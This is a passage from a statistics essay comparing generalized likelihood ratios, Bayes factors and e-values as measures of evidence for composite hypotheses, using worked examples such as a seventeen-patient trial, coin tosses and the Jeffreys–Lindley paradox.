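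A profile likelihood is the generalized ratio applied to a particular kind of set. The hypothesis "the difference is zero" is composite, with one member for every response rate the two groups could share, and the profile likelihood represents it by its best-fitting member. The generalized law extends this method to hypotheses that also do not specify the exact difference, such as "at most 10 points worse".

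### Entailment and large samples

If A implies B, every member of A is also a member of B, so the highest likelihood in A cannot exceed the highest in B. The generalized ratio therefore never favours a hypothesis over one that it entails. It would be odd, for example, to report that the evidence favours a rate above 0.5 over a rate above 0.2. A larger set gains nothing from its size alone, because adding θ₂ to a hypothesis that already contains θ₁ can change the ratio only if θ₂ fits better than θ₁.

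*Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm* (Bickel, 2014) claims that the generalized ratio is the only measure that combines this coherence with a link to Bayes' theorem. The link requires that, for each hypothesis, the measure equal the factor by which the data would change the odds under some prior. The generalized ratio meets this requirement because it is the factor by which the odds would change for someone certain in advance that the success rate was 9/17 if H1 was true and 0.2 if H0 was true. However, few people would hold that prior before seeing the data.

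The claim of uniqueness seems too strong. Bickel's formal condition requires a hypothesis to imply every other hypothesis with an equal or higher score. No numerical measure can meet it, because any two scores can be ranked, but in many pairs of hypotheses neither implies the other. If the condition is only that a hypothesis never scores higher than one it entails, other measures also meet it. Suppose three simple hypotheses have likelihoods of 1, 2 and 3. The generalized ratio for the first against its negation is 1/3. A measure that weights the other two equally uses 2.5 for the negation, which gives 1/2.5, or 0.4. This measure can otherwise match the generalized ratio without breaking either requirement.

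The second merit is that the ratio in favour of the set containing the truth grows without limit as data accumulate. Zhang proves this under standard conditions on the model, provided the truth isn't also on the edge of the other set. If the true success rate is 0.5, each additional patient multiplies the ratio for H1 over H0 by a geometric mean of about 1.25. There is no such progress under the requirement that every prior agree.

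The exception is when the true success rate lies on a boundary shared by the two hypotheses. If the rate is exactly 0.2, H0 is correct, but rates just above 0.2 fit almost equally well. Zhang shows that in large samples the ratio then behaves like exp(Z²/2) or exp(−Z²/2), depending on the sign of Z, a standard normal variable. However large the trial, the data favour the false H1 about half the time, though by a factor of 8 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The two hypotheses do not have to cover every possibility, so investigators can leave a gap between them, for instance by comparing "at most 0.2" with "at least 0.3". A true rate of 0.2 would then eventually produce strong evidence for H0.

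### Flexible sets

A set with more free parameters can fit more of the noise in the data. Suppose someone tosses ten coins many times each and compares "all ten are fair" with "at least one is not". The second hypothesis has ten separate probabilities that can be fitted to the results. Under Zhang's large-sample theory, if all the coins are fair, twice the logarithm of the ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. The table gives the resulting chance of a ratio of at least 8 against a true hypothesis of this kind.

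| Free parameters | Chance of a misleading ratio of 8 or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 94% |

Vieland asks how anyone could separate the part of such a ratio that reflects evidence from the part that maximization produces. The table also strengthens her broader objection that equal ratios need not mean equal evidence in different problems. If the null hypothesis were true, a ratio as high as 8 would be somewhat surprising with one free parameter, whereas a ratio below 8 would be surprising with ten.

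Zhang nevertheless argues for placing generalized ratios from different problems on a universal scale, regardless of the number of parameters. Different uses can still call for different amounts of evidence. In the dose-finding paper, Zhang calculates that common rules for cancer drugs raise or lower the dose at ratios below 2, whereas large confirmatory trials usually require 6.82. Acting on such low ratios may be reasonable with three to six patients at a dose, but this is a point about decisions and does not show that a ratio of 2 means the same thing in every problem.

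Maximization also prevents evidence from favoring an exact hypothesis over its negation. If a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, probabilities of heads arbitrarily close to 0.5 fit almost as well as 0.5, so the ratio for "exactly fair" against "not exactly fair" is 1. Any other number of heads would count against fairness. Vieland compares this to a thermometer whose mercury can rise but never fall.

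One reply is to replace the exact hypothesis with an interval. The same 500 heads favour "between 0.45 and 0.55" over "outside that range" by a factor of about 152. Bickel's 2012 paper reports that such intervals substantially reduce the probability of misleading evidence, even in small samples. But in the later paper, Bickel acknowledges that scientists still need to compare exact null hypotheses with composite alternatives, especially when they test many hypotheses at once. For these cases, he proposes combining the realistic model with a second, more restricted one, which limits how freely the alternatives can adapt to the data. Choosing the restriction requires a judgment about the problem that cannot be derived from the likelihoods.

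Vieland looks for a different summary of the likelihood function. In a coin-tossing example, she divides the highest likelihood ratio by the area under the graph of all the ratios. The result can favour either a fair coin or a biased one, and it grows more slowly as evidence accumulates, which matches her intuitions about evidence. She does not claim that it is correctly calibrated or would work in harder problems.

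### The lost error bound

The proof of the 1/k bound on misleading evidence requires the false hypothesis to be a single distribution. With maximization, a different member of H1 can represent the set for each outcome, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.

The trial shows by how much. Suppose the true success rate is 0.2, and let R(x) be the generalized ratio of H1 over H0 after x successes. Its expected value is

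$$E_{0.2}[R]=\sum_{x=0}^{17}P_{0.2}(x)\,R(x).$$

For four or more successes, R(x) is the probability of x at the best-fitting rate, x/17, divided by its probability at 0.2. Multiplying by P₀.₂(x) cancels the denominator, so each of these outcomes contributes the probability that its own best-fitting member gives it. For three or fewer, the best-fitting rate belongs to H0, and R(x) is below 1. Direct calculation gives:

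| Successes | Probability if the rate is 0.2 | Contribution to the expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.549 | 0.38 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.449 | 1.02 |
| 9 to 16 | 0.0026 | 1.93 |
| 17 | about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.00 |
| Total | 1 | 4.33 |

If H1 named any single rate, the expected ratio would be exactly 1. The last row before the total shows why maximization raises it. Seventeen successes would be extremely rare at a rate of 0.2 but certain at a rate of 1, so this outcome alone adds 1 to the expected ratio.

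When the expected ratio is above 1, the general proof of the bound no longer applies, but the bound sometimes still holds. In a single trial of seventeen patients with a rate of 0.2, the probability of a ratio of at least 91 is 0.0026, well below 1/91. Chernoff's inequality, a standard result about binomial probabilities, guarantees the bound for this one-sided comparison at any fixed sample size.

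The protection disappears if the investigators recompute the ratio after every patient and can continue for as long as they like. With a true rate of 0.2, they are certain to reach any chosen value of k eventually, though it may take an enormous number of patients. The bound can also fail without repeated looks at the data, as the ten coins show. Users of the generalized ratio can restore error control by calculating how often each value would occur if H0 were true, as a likelihood ratio test does. E-values control error differently, by building a limit on the expected value into the measure.

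### Searching for a better rival

*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* objects more generally that unless a hypothesis gives the data probability 1, someone can always construct a rival that fits better. The trick deck that matches whichever card appears is one such rival. Royall replied that the card is strong evidence for the matching trick deck, and that people remain unconvinced only because they already thought trick decks improbable.

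Mayo's post gives two answers. First, a hypothesis built to fit the data may be perfectly plausible, so a low prior cannot account for the difference between proposing it before and after seeing the data. Second, relying on priors leaves the investigator to detect bias, and the investigator may be the most biased person involved. The post compares the likelihoodist to a marksman who fires at a barn, paints a target around the holes and then claims to be a good shot.

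Michael Lew, a pharmacologist who defends likelihood methods, replied in the comments that the compared likelihoods must come from the same statistical model. This would rule out comparing an ordinary hypothesis with "whatever happened had to happen". Lew's *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015) defends the likelihood principle against the same kind of counterexample. But requiring a single model doesn't exclude the trick deck, because one model can include the ordinary deck and all 52 trick decks, each with definite probabilities for every card.

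A better reply is that the generalized ratio limits the search to a set the investigators have named. In the trial, H1 has only one free parameter, and if the true rate were 0.2, searching through it would produce a ratio of at least 91 only about once in 390 trials. That is a reason to take the result seriously, and *How likelihoodists exaggerate evidence from statistical tests* likewise accepts these data as very strong evidence for a rate above 0.2. However, this reply uses the probabilities of results that did not occur, so anyone who gives it concedes Mayo's point that the fit alone is not enough and gives up strict adherence to the likelihood principle.

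### Combining studies

For simple hypotheses, researchers can multiply the likelihood ratios from independent studies. They cannot do this with generalized ratios, because different studies may have different best-fitting members. Suppose a second trial of the new treatment yields five successes in seventeen patients, which alone favours H1 by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying this by the first trial's ratio of 91 would give about 140, but the ratio for the pooled data, with fourteen successes in 34 patients, is only 52.

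The second trial therefore reduces the ratio from 91 to 52, even though it favours H1 on its own. Vieland considers this a serious defect because weaker evidence for a hypothesis ought to add to stronger evidence for it. In her analogy, a matching blood type does not weaken the case against a suspect whose DNA already matches. Chalom and Prado regard the fact that the ratios from separate trials do not multiply to give the combined ratio as the greatest problem with the generalized law.

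The objection is weaker when the full data are available. Researchers can multiply the two likelihood functions value by value and then maximize the result, which gives the figure of 52. They lose information only if each study publishes its ratio without its likelihood function.

The fall from 91 to 52 occurs because the second trial counts against the success rates that made the first trial such strong evidence. Five successes in seventeen favour 0.2 over 0.5 by a factor of about 2.9. In the blood-type analogy, by contrast, both tests support the same simple hypothesis about the same suspect. The fall is not due solely to maximization, since adding the second trial also roughly halves the Bayes factor if every success rate within each set is equally plausible in advance.

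### Many nuisance parameters

In 1948 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described a problem in which maximizing over nuisance parameters gives the wrong answer, even with unlimited data. Suppose someone weighs each of many suitcases twice to estimate how widely a cheap scale's readings scatter. The readings are normally distributed around each suitcase's true weight, with the same variance σ², the quantity of interest, for every suitcase. Each suitcase also adds a nuisance parameter, its unknown true weight.

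The profile likelihood sets each weight to the midpoint of its two readings, which is the value that fits them best. In total squared distance, the readings are always at least as close to their midpoint as to the true weight. The average squared distance is σ² from the true weight but only σ²/2 from the midpoint. As the number of suitcases grows, the profile likelihood therefore concentrates around half the true variance.

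The resulting evidence can be strongly misleading. With typical data, each suitcase adds ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.193, to the logarithm of the ratio in favour of half the true variance over the true variance. The ratio reaches about 48 after twenty suitcases and about 240 million after a hundred. Zhang's large-sample theorem does not apply here, because it requires a fixed set of parameters and each new suitcase adds an unknown weight.

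An investigator can fix the problem in this example by using only the likelihood of the differences between each suitcase's two readings, which do not depend on its weight. That likelihood concentrates around the true variance. Bickel's version of the law permits such substitutes for the profile likelihood, but Bickel notes that the choice among them may depend on criteria outside the statistical model. Not every problem has a quantity like the difference between two readings. Zhang also acknowledges "pathological examples" in which the law is of questionable value, while defending its performance in late-stage clinical trials.

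### Other ways to extend the law

The biostatistician Jeffrey Blume, another defender of Royall's approach, objects that there is no unique way to extend the law of likelihood to sets. According to Bickel, Blume also argues in *Likelihood and Composite Hypotheses* (2013) that there is no need to assign a strength of evidence to a composite hypothesis, since the likelihood function already shows which distributions the data support better than others.

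Zhang answers that many problems lack a unique solution, and that statisticians already choose among several ways to handle nuisance parameters. Zhang considers using the best-fitting member the most objective rule for sets, because using the worst-fitting member leads to absurd results and averaging requires information from outside the data. These are good reasons to prefer it to the other two rules, but they do not establish that the resulting ratio measures the strength of evidence for a set.

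*From Likelihood to Plausibility* gives the example of an urn containing four balls, each black or white, from which someone draws a white one. To measure how strongly this favours "two or three of the balls are white" over "one or two are white", the paper adds a model of how chance produces the colour. In one model, the balls are numbered, starting with the white ones, and chance picks a number. This gives the ratio of the highest likelihoods, 1.5. In the other, chance separately determines the colour that would be drawn for each possible number of white balls, which gives 1.4. Both models give a white draw the same probability for any given number of white balls, so the likelihood function cannot determine which answer is right.

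## Averaging over the members

In the trial with five patients and no successes, comparing "either 1/4 or 3/4" with 1/2 requires weights for the two success rates. With equal weights, the probability of five failures under "either 1/4 or 3/4" is the average of 0.237 and 0.001, which is 0.119. Under 1/2 it is 0.031, so the data favour the composite hypothesis by a factor of 3.8.

The weights form a prior distribution over the members of the set. Each member's probabilities for the possible outcomes add up to 1, and so do those of any weighted average of the members. A composite hypothesis with weights attached is therefore a simple hypothesis, and the law of likelihood applies to it. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two such averages:

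$$B=\frac{\int_{H_1} P_\theta(x)\,w_1(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_{H_0} P_\theta(x)\,w_0(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

*History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) describes how the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys developed tests based on this ratio in the 1930s. The odds on H1 after seeing the data are the initial odds multiplied by B. People who disagree about the initial odds can still agree on B, but only if they share the weights w₁ and w₀. Cousins (2013) warns in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* that the usual presentation can suggest that nothing in B is subjective. According to Bickel, likelihoodists confined their law to simple hypotheses mainly to avoid choosing such weights.

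### Known weights and assumed weights

Some weights describe a physical process. Suppose the café owner's records show that 40 per cent of comment cards come from weekends. If 5 per cent of weekday cards and 20 per cent of weekend cards contain complaints, the chance of a complaint on a randomly chosen card is 11 per cent. "Service has not changed" is then a simple hypothesis, and the owner's opinions do not affect it. Without records, she would have to assume what share of cards come from weekends.

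Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, makes the same distinction for hypotheses as a whole. About 9.2 people in 100,000 in England have tuberculosis, which gives an objective basis for the probability that a randomly chosen person has it. There is no comparable basis for assigning a probability to general relativity. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Tokhadze quotes, says there would be one if God had picked the true theories by drawing balls from an urn and we knew what the urn contained.

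Known and assumed weights also give different results when there is more than one observation. If half of all cards come from weekends and the owner draws two at random from a large box, the chance of two complaints is 0.125², or 0.0156. If instead the whole box came from either weekdays or weekends, and she gives each possibility a probability of one half, the chance of a complaint on the first card is still 0.125, but the chance of two is the average of 0.05² and 0.2², or 0.0213. A complaint on the first card makes it more likely that the box came from weekends, which raises the chance of a complaint on the second. A prior over an unknown quantity has this effect because the same value applies to every observation.

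### The trial under six priors

For the trial, nobody has records of how often new treatments have each success rate, so the weights are assumptions. The values below are calculated from the binomial formula, not taken from published results. "Uniform" means every rate in the range has equal weight.

| Weights within H1 | H0 uniform from 0 to 0.2 | All of H0's weight at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.2 to 1 | 274 | 33 |
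| Uniform from 0.2 to 0.3 | 44 | 5.3 |
| Uniform from 0.8 to 1 | 4.7 | 0.57 |

For the first entry, the average probability of nine successes is 0.0694 over H1 and 0.000253 over H0. Putting all of H0's weight at 0.2 raises the probability under H0 to 0.00209 and reduces the Bayes factor to 33. The bottom right entry favours H0 by a factor of about 1.8, because someone who expects a better treatment to work in at least 80 per cent of patients would not expect eight failures.

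The ratio of average likelihoods, 274, is three times the generalized likelihood ratio, 91, because averaging lowers H0's likelihood more than H1's. Averaging always lowers the likelihood of a set whose members fit unequally well. Here it reduces H1's likelihood by a factor of 2.8 from its maximum and H0's by a factor of 8.3, since success rates near zero fit nine successes very badly. An investigator who considers such rates absurd for a treatment meant to match the standard one should not use them to lower H0's likelihood.

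Bayes factors also lack the coherence of the generalized ratio. With every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the Bayes factor for "between 0.4 and 0.7" against its negation is 9.7, but for "at least 0.4" it is only 4.3, even though the first hypothesis implies the second. The larger set includes rates above 0.7, most of which fit the data poorly. Bickel counts this as a failing in a measure of evidence, but it is less troubling if B measures a change in opinion. The data raise the probability of the narrower hypothesis from 30 to 81 per cent, and of the wider one from 60 to 87 per cent. The wider hypothesis is more probable both before and after the data, but its probability could rise less because it started higher.

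### The cost of flexibility

Averaging limits the advantage a hypothesis can gain by being compatible with many outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times. If the coin is fair, the number of heads has a 96 per cent chance of falling between 40 and 60. A second hypothesis allows any probability of heads and treats them all as equally plausible. Averaging over them gives each number of heads from 0 to 100 the same chance, 1/101. The data strongly favour the second hypothesis after 90 heads, but after 55 heads they favour a fair coin by a factor of 4.9.

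The effect multiplies with the number of free parameters. Suppose someone tosses ten coins 100 times each, and five land heads 55 times and the other five 45 times. Departures of this size are typical of fair coins, but the generalized likelihood ratio favours "at least one is not fair" over "all ten are fair" by a factor of 150. If each coin's probability of heads has its own uniform prior from 0 to 1, the Bayes factor favours "all ten are fair" by a factor of about 8 million.

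The Bayes factor of 8 million depends heavily on the prior. If each coin's probability of heads is uniform only from 0.4 to 0.6, the Bayes factor in favour of fairness is about 4. Both results sensibly favour fairness, but anyone who reports the larger one should explain why a coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time was a serious possibility.

Averaging also restores the 1/k bound on misleading evidence when H0 is simple, because the averaged H1 is a single distribution and the proof for two simple hypotheses applies. If H0 is composite, the bound holds only as a weighted average over its members. In the trial, with both priors uniform, the expected Bayes factor is 1 if the true rate is drawn at random from H0's prior, but about 9.8 if the true rate is exactly 0.2.

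### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

With a wide prior, the Bayes factor can strongly favour an exact hypothesis that a significance test would reject. The following figures are from *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013), applied here to a suitcase.

Someone weighs the suitcase 16,818 times on a scale whose readings have a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, and the average reading is 20.015 kilograms. H0 is that the suitcase weighs exactly 20 kilograms, and H1 is that it has some other weight. The standard error of the average is 0.0077 kilograms, so the average lies 1.96 standard errors from 20 kilograms, and a conventional test rejects H0 at the 5 per cent level. But if the prior for the suitcase's weight under H1 is a normal distribution centred on 20 kilograms with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, the Bayes factor is 19 in favour of H0. Someone who started at even odds would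 then be 95 per cent confident that the suitcase weighs exactly 20 kilograms.

An approximation that Cousins derives explains the result. Let z be the distance from H0 in standard errors, s the standard error, and τ the standard deviation of the prior under H1. If τ is much larger than s, then

$$B\approx\frac{s}{\tau}\,e^{z^2/2}.$$

The exponential term, which is the generalized likelihood ratio, is 6.8 here, so even the best-fitting weight matches the readings only moderately better than 20 kilograms does. The term s/τ, sometimes called the Ockham factor, is about 1/130, because the prior under H1 covers a much wider range of weights than is consistent with the readings. Multiplying the two gives 0.053, or 1/19.

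The formula shows two ways to produce the conflict. With z fixed, more readings reduce s and push B towards H0, although the p-value stays the same. This is the usual form of the paradox, which the statistician Dennis Lindley made famous in 1957. A wider prior has the same effect without any new data. Increasing τ from 1 to 100 kilograms would raise the factor in favour of H0 from 19 to about 1,900, because H1 would put more probability on suitcases of implausible size. The statistician Maurice Bartlett pointed out this dependence on width within months of Lindley's article. A very wide prior strongly favours H0 in this kind of test, even if an investigator chooses it to avoid taking a position.

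With an infinitely wide "prior", whose weights do not add up to a finite total, the Bayes factor B does not even have a definite value, because multiplying all the weights by an arbitrary constant multiplies B too. Robert takes the paradox mainly as a reason not to use such priors in tests of exact hypotheses.

Wagenmakers and Ly show that Jeffreys had already derived the effect in 1935 and considered it desirable. He thought any sensible measure of evidence must depend on the sample size as well as the number of standard errors. Robert adds that z would not stay at 1.96 as the readings accumulated if H0 were false. If the suitcase weighs 20.015 kilograms, four times as many readings would typically put z near 3.9, and the Bayes factor would then be about 8 in favour of H1. For any fixed departure from 20 kilograms, the evidence therefore favours H0 only temporarily, though this can last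 for many readings if the departure is small.

Writers still disagree about the cause. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the paradox to using an exact null hypothesis instead of a small range of acceptable values. Using a range resolves the conflict for the suitcase if "20 kilograms" really means "within 50 grams of 20 kilograms", because an average of 20.015 then agrees with H0 and neither method rejects it. But Cousins finds that the conflict persists whenever H0's range is much narrower than the standard error, which is itself much narrower than H1's range. This is common in particle physics, where researchers test hypotheses such as "the photon has no mass" and take them literally. In some experiments, H1's range is wide enough to reverse a result four standard errors from H0, where the generalized likelihood ratio is about 3,000. Wagenmakers and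 Ly likewise find that the paradox arises without an exact hypothesis, provided the prior is more concentrated around zero effect under H0 than under H1.

*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, so the Bayes factor no longer depends on it. This removes one form of the paradox, but an investigator with real information about the likely size of the effect would have to ignore that information to use these priors.

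One-sided questions are less vulnerable to the paradox. For the same readings, suppose H0 is "at most 20 kilograms" and H1 is "more than 20 kilograms", and each has its half of a wide normal prior centred on 20. The Bayes factor is then 39 in favour of H1, and widening the prior barely changes it, because the extra width lowers both averages equally. The trial is one-sided too, so a Bayes factor computed with wide priors for both hypotheses will not show the paradox. The paradox reappears in a milder form if all of H0's prior weight is at 0.2.

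### The theory and its negation

Averaging over a set requires a list of its members, and the hypothesis "this theory is false" has no complete list. Sober made this problem central to his defence of likelihoodism. General relativity gives a definite probability to a measurement of how far starlight bends near the sun, but its negation does not, because the negation includes Newton's theory, every other known rival and theories nobody has thought of. Philosophers call the unlisted remainder a catch-all hypothesis. Its likelihood depends on what the missing theories predict and how plausible each one is.

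The statistician George Barnard raised the problem in a discussion published in 1962, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints. Probabilities add up to 1 only if they cover every possibility, and Barnard doubted that anyone could list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Likelihoods don't have to add up to 1, so we can compare two stated theories without considering the rest.

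Bayesians reply that they can divide the negation into parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor considering several listed diseases and a catch-all, "some other disease". When researchers discover a new disease, it becomes a separate hypothesis and the catch-all shrinks. The odds between two listed diseases do not depend on the catch-all.

The catch-all can also matter less than its unknown likelihood suggests. Suppose a doctor gives diseases A and B a 45 per cent probability each and leaves 10 per cent for anything else. The symptoms have a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, but their probability under the catch-all could be anything from 0 to 1. The evidence then favours A over "not A" by a factor between 1.7 and 3.7. The doctor can report this range without knowing what the other diseases are, but she has to decide how much probability to leave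 for them. Medical records can guide that decision for a common complaint, but there is little to guide the same decision for a fundamental theory of physics.

Likelihoodists avoid the problem by comparing only hypotheses with definite likelihoods. *Likelihoodism, Bayesianism, and relational confirmation* (Fitelson 2007) argues that this leads to wrong verdicts. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary deck and learns only that it is a spade. The probability of drawing a spade is 1 if the card is the ace of spades and 1/2 if the card is black. Under the law of likelihood, the evidence therefore favours "ace of spades" over "black". But the evidence proves that the card is black, while the odds against the ace of spades are still 12 to 1.

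The difference comes from the negations. If the card is not the ace of spades, the chance of a spade is 12/51, so the evidence favours "ace of spades" over its negation by a factor of 4.25. If the card is not black, it cannot be a spade. On Fitelson's view, evidence favours one hypothesis over another when it supports the first more strongly, and measuring that support requires the likelihood of each negation. Which hypothesis the evidence favours then depends on catch-alls and their weights.

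A likelihoodist can answer that "ace of spades" and "black" are not rivals, since both can be true. Tokhadze states the law only for competing hypotheses. This restriction excludes the card example but not the trial, where H1 and H0 cannot both be true. It also means that the law cannot be used to compare a specific theory with a more general one that it implies, which scientists sometimes want to do.

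### Reporting a range

An investigator who cannot defend a single prior can calculate the Bayes factor for every prior in some class and report the lowest and highest values. If the class includes all priors, this range is useless in the trial, because putting all of each set's prior weight on one suitably chosen rate can produce any positive Bayes factor.

Modest restrictions on the priors greatly narrow the range of possible Bayes factors. Suppose H1's prior is uniform from 0.2 up to some limit between 0.3 and 1, and H0's is uniform from some lower limit up to 0.2. Direct calculation then gives a Bayes factor between 5.3 and about 420. It is lowest when H1's range stops at 0.3 and H0's shrinks towards 0.2, and highest when H1's range stops at about 0.66 and H0's extends down to zero. The data therefore favour H1 by a factor of at least 5 for every prior in the class.

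A much larger class contains every prior whose density never rises as the rate moves away from 0.2 in either direction. Someone might choose it because small departures from the standard treatment's success rate are more common than large ones. Any such density is a mixture of uniform densities that begin at 0.2, so its average likelihood lies between the lowest and highest of their average likelihoods. The upper bound on the Bayes factor remains about 420. The lower bound falls to 1, because the class includes priors that put almost all their weight very close to 0.2 on both sides. The data therefore do not count against H1 under any prior in the class, but their support for H1 can be arbitrarily weak.

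Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage applied this approach to exact null hypotheses in 1963. When z is 1.96, the Bayes factor cannot exceed the generalized likelihood ratio of 6.8, whatever the prior under H1, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Someone who starts at even odds must therefore give H0 a probability of at least 13 per cent, although the p-value is 0.05. James Berger and Thomas Sellke obtained tighter bounds in 1987 by considering narrower classes of priors. If the prior under H1 is symmetric around the null value and never increases with distance from it, the Bayes factor is at most about 2.4, so the probability of H0 is at least 29 per cent, again starting from even odds.

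These bounds are valuable because readers can use them without accepting a particular prior. A result that barely passes the usual 5 per cent threshold is weak evidence against an exact hypothesis on any of these priors. The bounds do not limit how strongly the same data may favour H0, since a wide enough prior can always lower the ratio further.

The analyst still has to justify the choice of class. If the doctors in the trial know of treatments that either cure nearly everyone or do no better than the standard one, a class that excludes priors with a peak near 0.9 is wrong for them. But it is often easier to argue about whether to exclude such priors than about one exact curve. Engineers who use conservative Bayesian inference for safety claims similarly report the least favourable result that their partial prior knowledge permits.

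### Weights that data can and cannot correct

Data can correct many prior weights. After the first trial, success rates near 0.5 gain weight within H1, and rates just below 0.2 gain weight within H0. Researchers need these updated weights to combine studies. With uniform priors, the second trial's five successes in seventeen patients favour H1 by a factor of 1.6, but multiplying the first trial's factor of 274 by 1.6 gives the wrong combined Bayes factor. With the updated weights, the second trial's factor is 0.52, and multiplying 274 by 0.52 gives 142, the same Bayes factor as a single calculation for all 34 patients.

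If the prior gives a member zero weight, its weight stays at zero whatever the data. For example, a prior that spreads H1 over success rates from 0.2 to 0.3 excludes a rate of 0.5, however many patients are treated successfully.

The width of a prior has a more limited but permanent effect on the Bayes factor. With enough readings, two people with different wide priors will agree about how much the suitcase weighs if it does not weigh exactly 20 kilograms. But Cousins notes that their Bayes factors will still differ by the ratio of their prior densities at that weight. If one person's density there is a hundred times the other's, her Bayes factor will be too, however many more readings they take. This difference becomes unimportant only when the evidence is so strong that both Bayes factors lead to the same conclusion.

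Other weights stay exactly as they were because the data do not depend on the quantity they concern. The clinic that publishes every success and only some failures provides an example. Suppose the success rate is 0.5 under H1 and 0.2 under H0, and that the clinic publishes either every failure or a quarter of them. Let p be the prior probability that it publishes every failure, which is the same under both hypotheses. If half the published results are successes, two explanations fit equally well: a rate of 0.5 with full publication, and a rate of 0.2 with one failure in four published. The other two combinations soon drop out as results accumulate, and the Bayes factor approaches

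$$B\to\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If p is 0.9, nine successes among seventeen published results give a Bayes factor of 8.2, and a million more results in the same proportion would raise it only to 9. As such results accumulate, the factor approaches 1 if p is 0.5 and 1/9 if p is 0.1. Even with a million results, it would reflect little more than someone's opinion about the clinic's publication policy.

Forecasts can contain the same kind of weight. With years of dated comment cards, the café owner could know exactly how often weekday and weekend customers complain, but not what share of next year's customers will come at weekends if that depends on a new office building across the street. Her forecast of the overall complaint rate could still be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent, and averaging over that range would only replace the missing information with her assumption about the building.

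## Betting against every member at once

In the trial example, the Bayes factor with uniform priors has an expected value of about 9.8 if the true success rate is exactly 0.2. If that Bayes factor were the payoff on a one-dollar bet against H0, the bettor would expect a profit of nearly nine dollars even though H0 is true. An e-value is the payoff on a one-dollar bet whose expected payoff is at most one dollar whichever member of H0 is true, so a large e-value is a reason to doubt every member.

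Statisticians have used such bets since at least 1970. But researchers agreed on their name only in 2020 (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2025, *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*).

### The betting game

Suppose first that the hypothesis is simple, meaning that it specifies a single success rate, here 0.2. Before each patient's result, a bettor can buy a ticket with one payoff for a success and another for a failure. Neither payoff can be negative, and the expected payoff at a rate of 0.2 cannot exceed the price. A bettor who suspects that the rate is 0.5 might pay $1 for a ticket that returns $2.50 after a success and $0.625 after a failure. At a rate of 0.2, the expected payoff is 0.2 × $2.50 + 0.8 × $0.625 = $1, which equals the price.

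She starts with one dollar and reinvests everything after each patient. Nine successes and eight failures leave her with 2.5⁹ × 0.625⁸, or about 89 dollars. This is also the likelihood ratio of a success probability of 0.5 to one of 0.2, because the ticket pays 0.5/0.2 for a success and 0.5/0.8 for a failure. In general, a likelihood ratio with a simple hypothesis in the denominator is the payoff of a fair bet against that hypothesis.

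Let W be the payoff, which depends on the data. W is an e-value for H0 if it is never negative and

$$E_P[W]\le 1\quad\text{for every } P \text{ in } H_0.$$

A limit on misleading evidence follows from Markov's inequality. Since W is at least k whenever it reaches k, and never below zero, its expected value is at least k times the probability of reaching k. Therefore

$$k\,P(W\ge k)\le E_P[W]\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(W\ge k)\le \frac{1}{k}.$$

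This is the 1/k bound that holds for simple hypotheses, and it now holds under every member of H0.

An e-process extends the idea to data that arrive over time. It is a sequence of payoffs whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the bettor stops, provided she bases the decision to stop only on the data so far. In 1939 Jean Ville proved a stronger form of Markov's inequality for this kind of game. If H0 is true, the probability that the bettor's money ever reaches k dollars is at most 1/k.

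Testing a composite hypothesis H0 is like betting at a separate table for each member of H0, with prices that are fair under that member. The bettor puts one dollar on every table, and the same data settle all the bets. As Chugg and colleagues explain, an e-value is at most the smallest of these payoffs. A large e-value therefore requires a large payoff at every table. If H0 is true, the smallest payoff cannot exceed the payoff at the true member's table, where the bettor expects to get back no more than a dollar.

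### An e-value for the trial

The investigators do not know which success rate above 0.2 to bet on, so suppose they spread their dollar evenly over all of them. After x successes among the seventeen patients, the payoff is the average likelihood over H1 divided by the likelihood at 0.2:

$$W(x)=\frac{1}{0.8}\int_{0.2}^{1}\left(\frac{\theta}{0.2}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-\theta}{0.8}\right)^{17-x}d\theta.$$

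Nine successes give a ratio of 0.0694/0.00209, or about 33. The construction guarantees a fair bet against a rate of 0.2, but H0 also contains every lower rate, and a short proof covers those too.

1. Take one rate θ from H1, and let θ₀ be the true rate. A success multiplies the money bet on θ by θ/0.2, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − θ)/0.8. The expected multiplier for one patient is θ₀ × θ/0.2 + (1 − θ₀) × (1 − θ)/0.8.
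2. At θ₀ = 0.2 this equals 1. A lower θ₀ makes successes rarer, and successes have the larger multiplier, so the expected multiplier is below 1.
3. The patients are independent, so the expected payoff after all seventeen is the expected multiplier to the seventeenth power, which is at most 1.
4. W averages these payoffs over θ, and an average of payoffs with expected values of at most 1 also has an expected value of at most 1.

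Lower rates make the bet worse for the bettor. If the true rate is 0.1, a dollar bet on 0.5 has an expected payoff of about three cents.

Because the proof works patient by patient, W is also an e-process. If the success rate is at most 0.2, the probability that the payoff ever reaches 33 is at most 3 per cent, even if the investigators check it after every patient and keep recruiting for years. The generalized likelihood ratio would be certain to reach 33 eventually if the rate were exactly 0.2.

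When nobody looks early, the guarantee gives a looser bound than a conventional test would. In a trial of exactly seventeen patients, the probability of nine or more successes at a rate of 0.2 is 0.0026. That is the p-value from a conventional test, whereas the e-value alone supports only the bound of 0.03.

### Why the best-fitting ratio is larger

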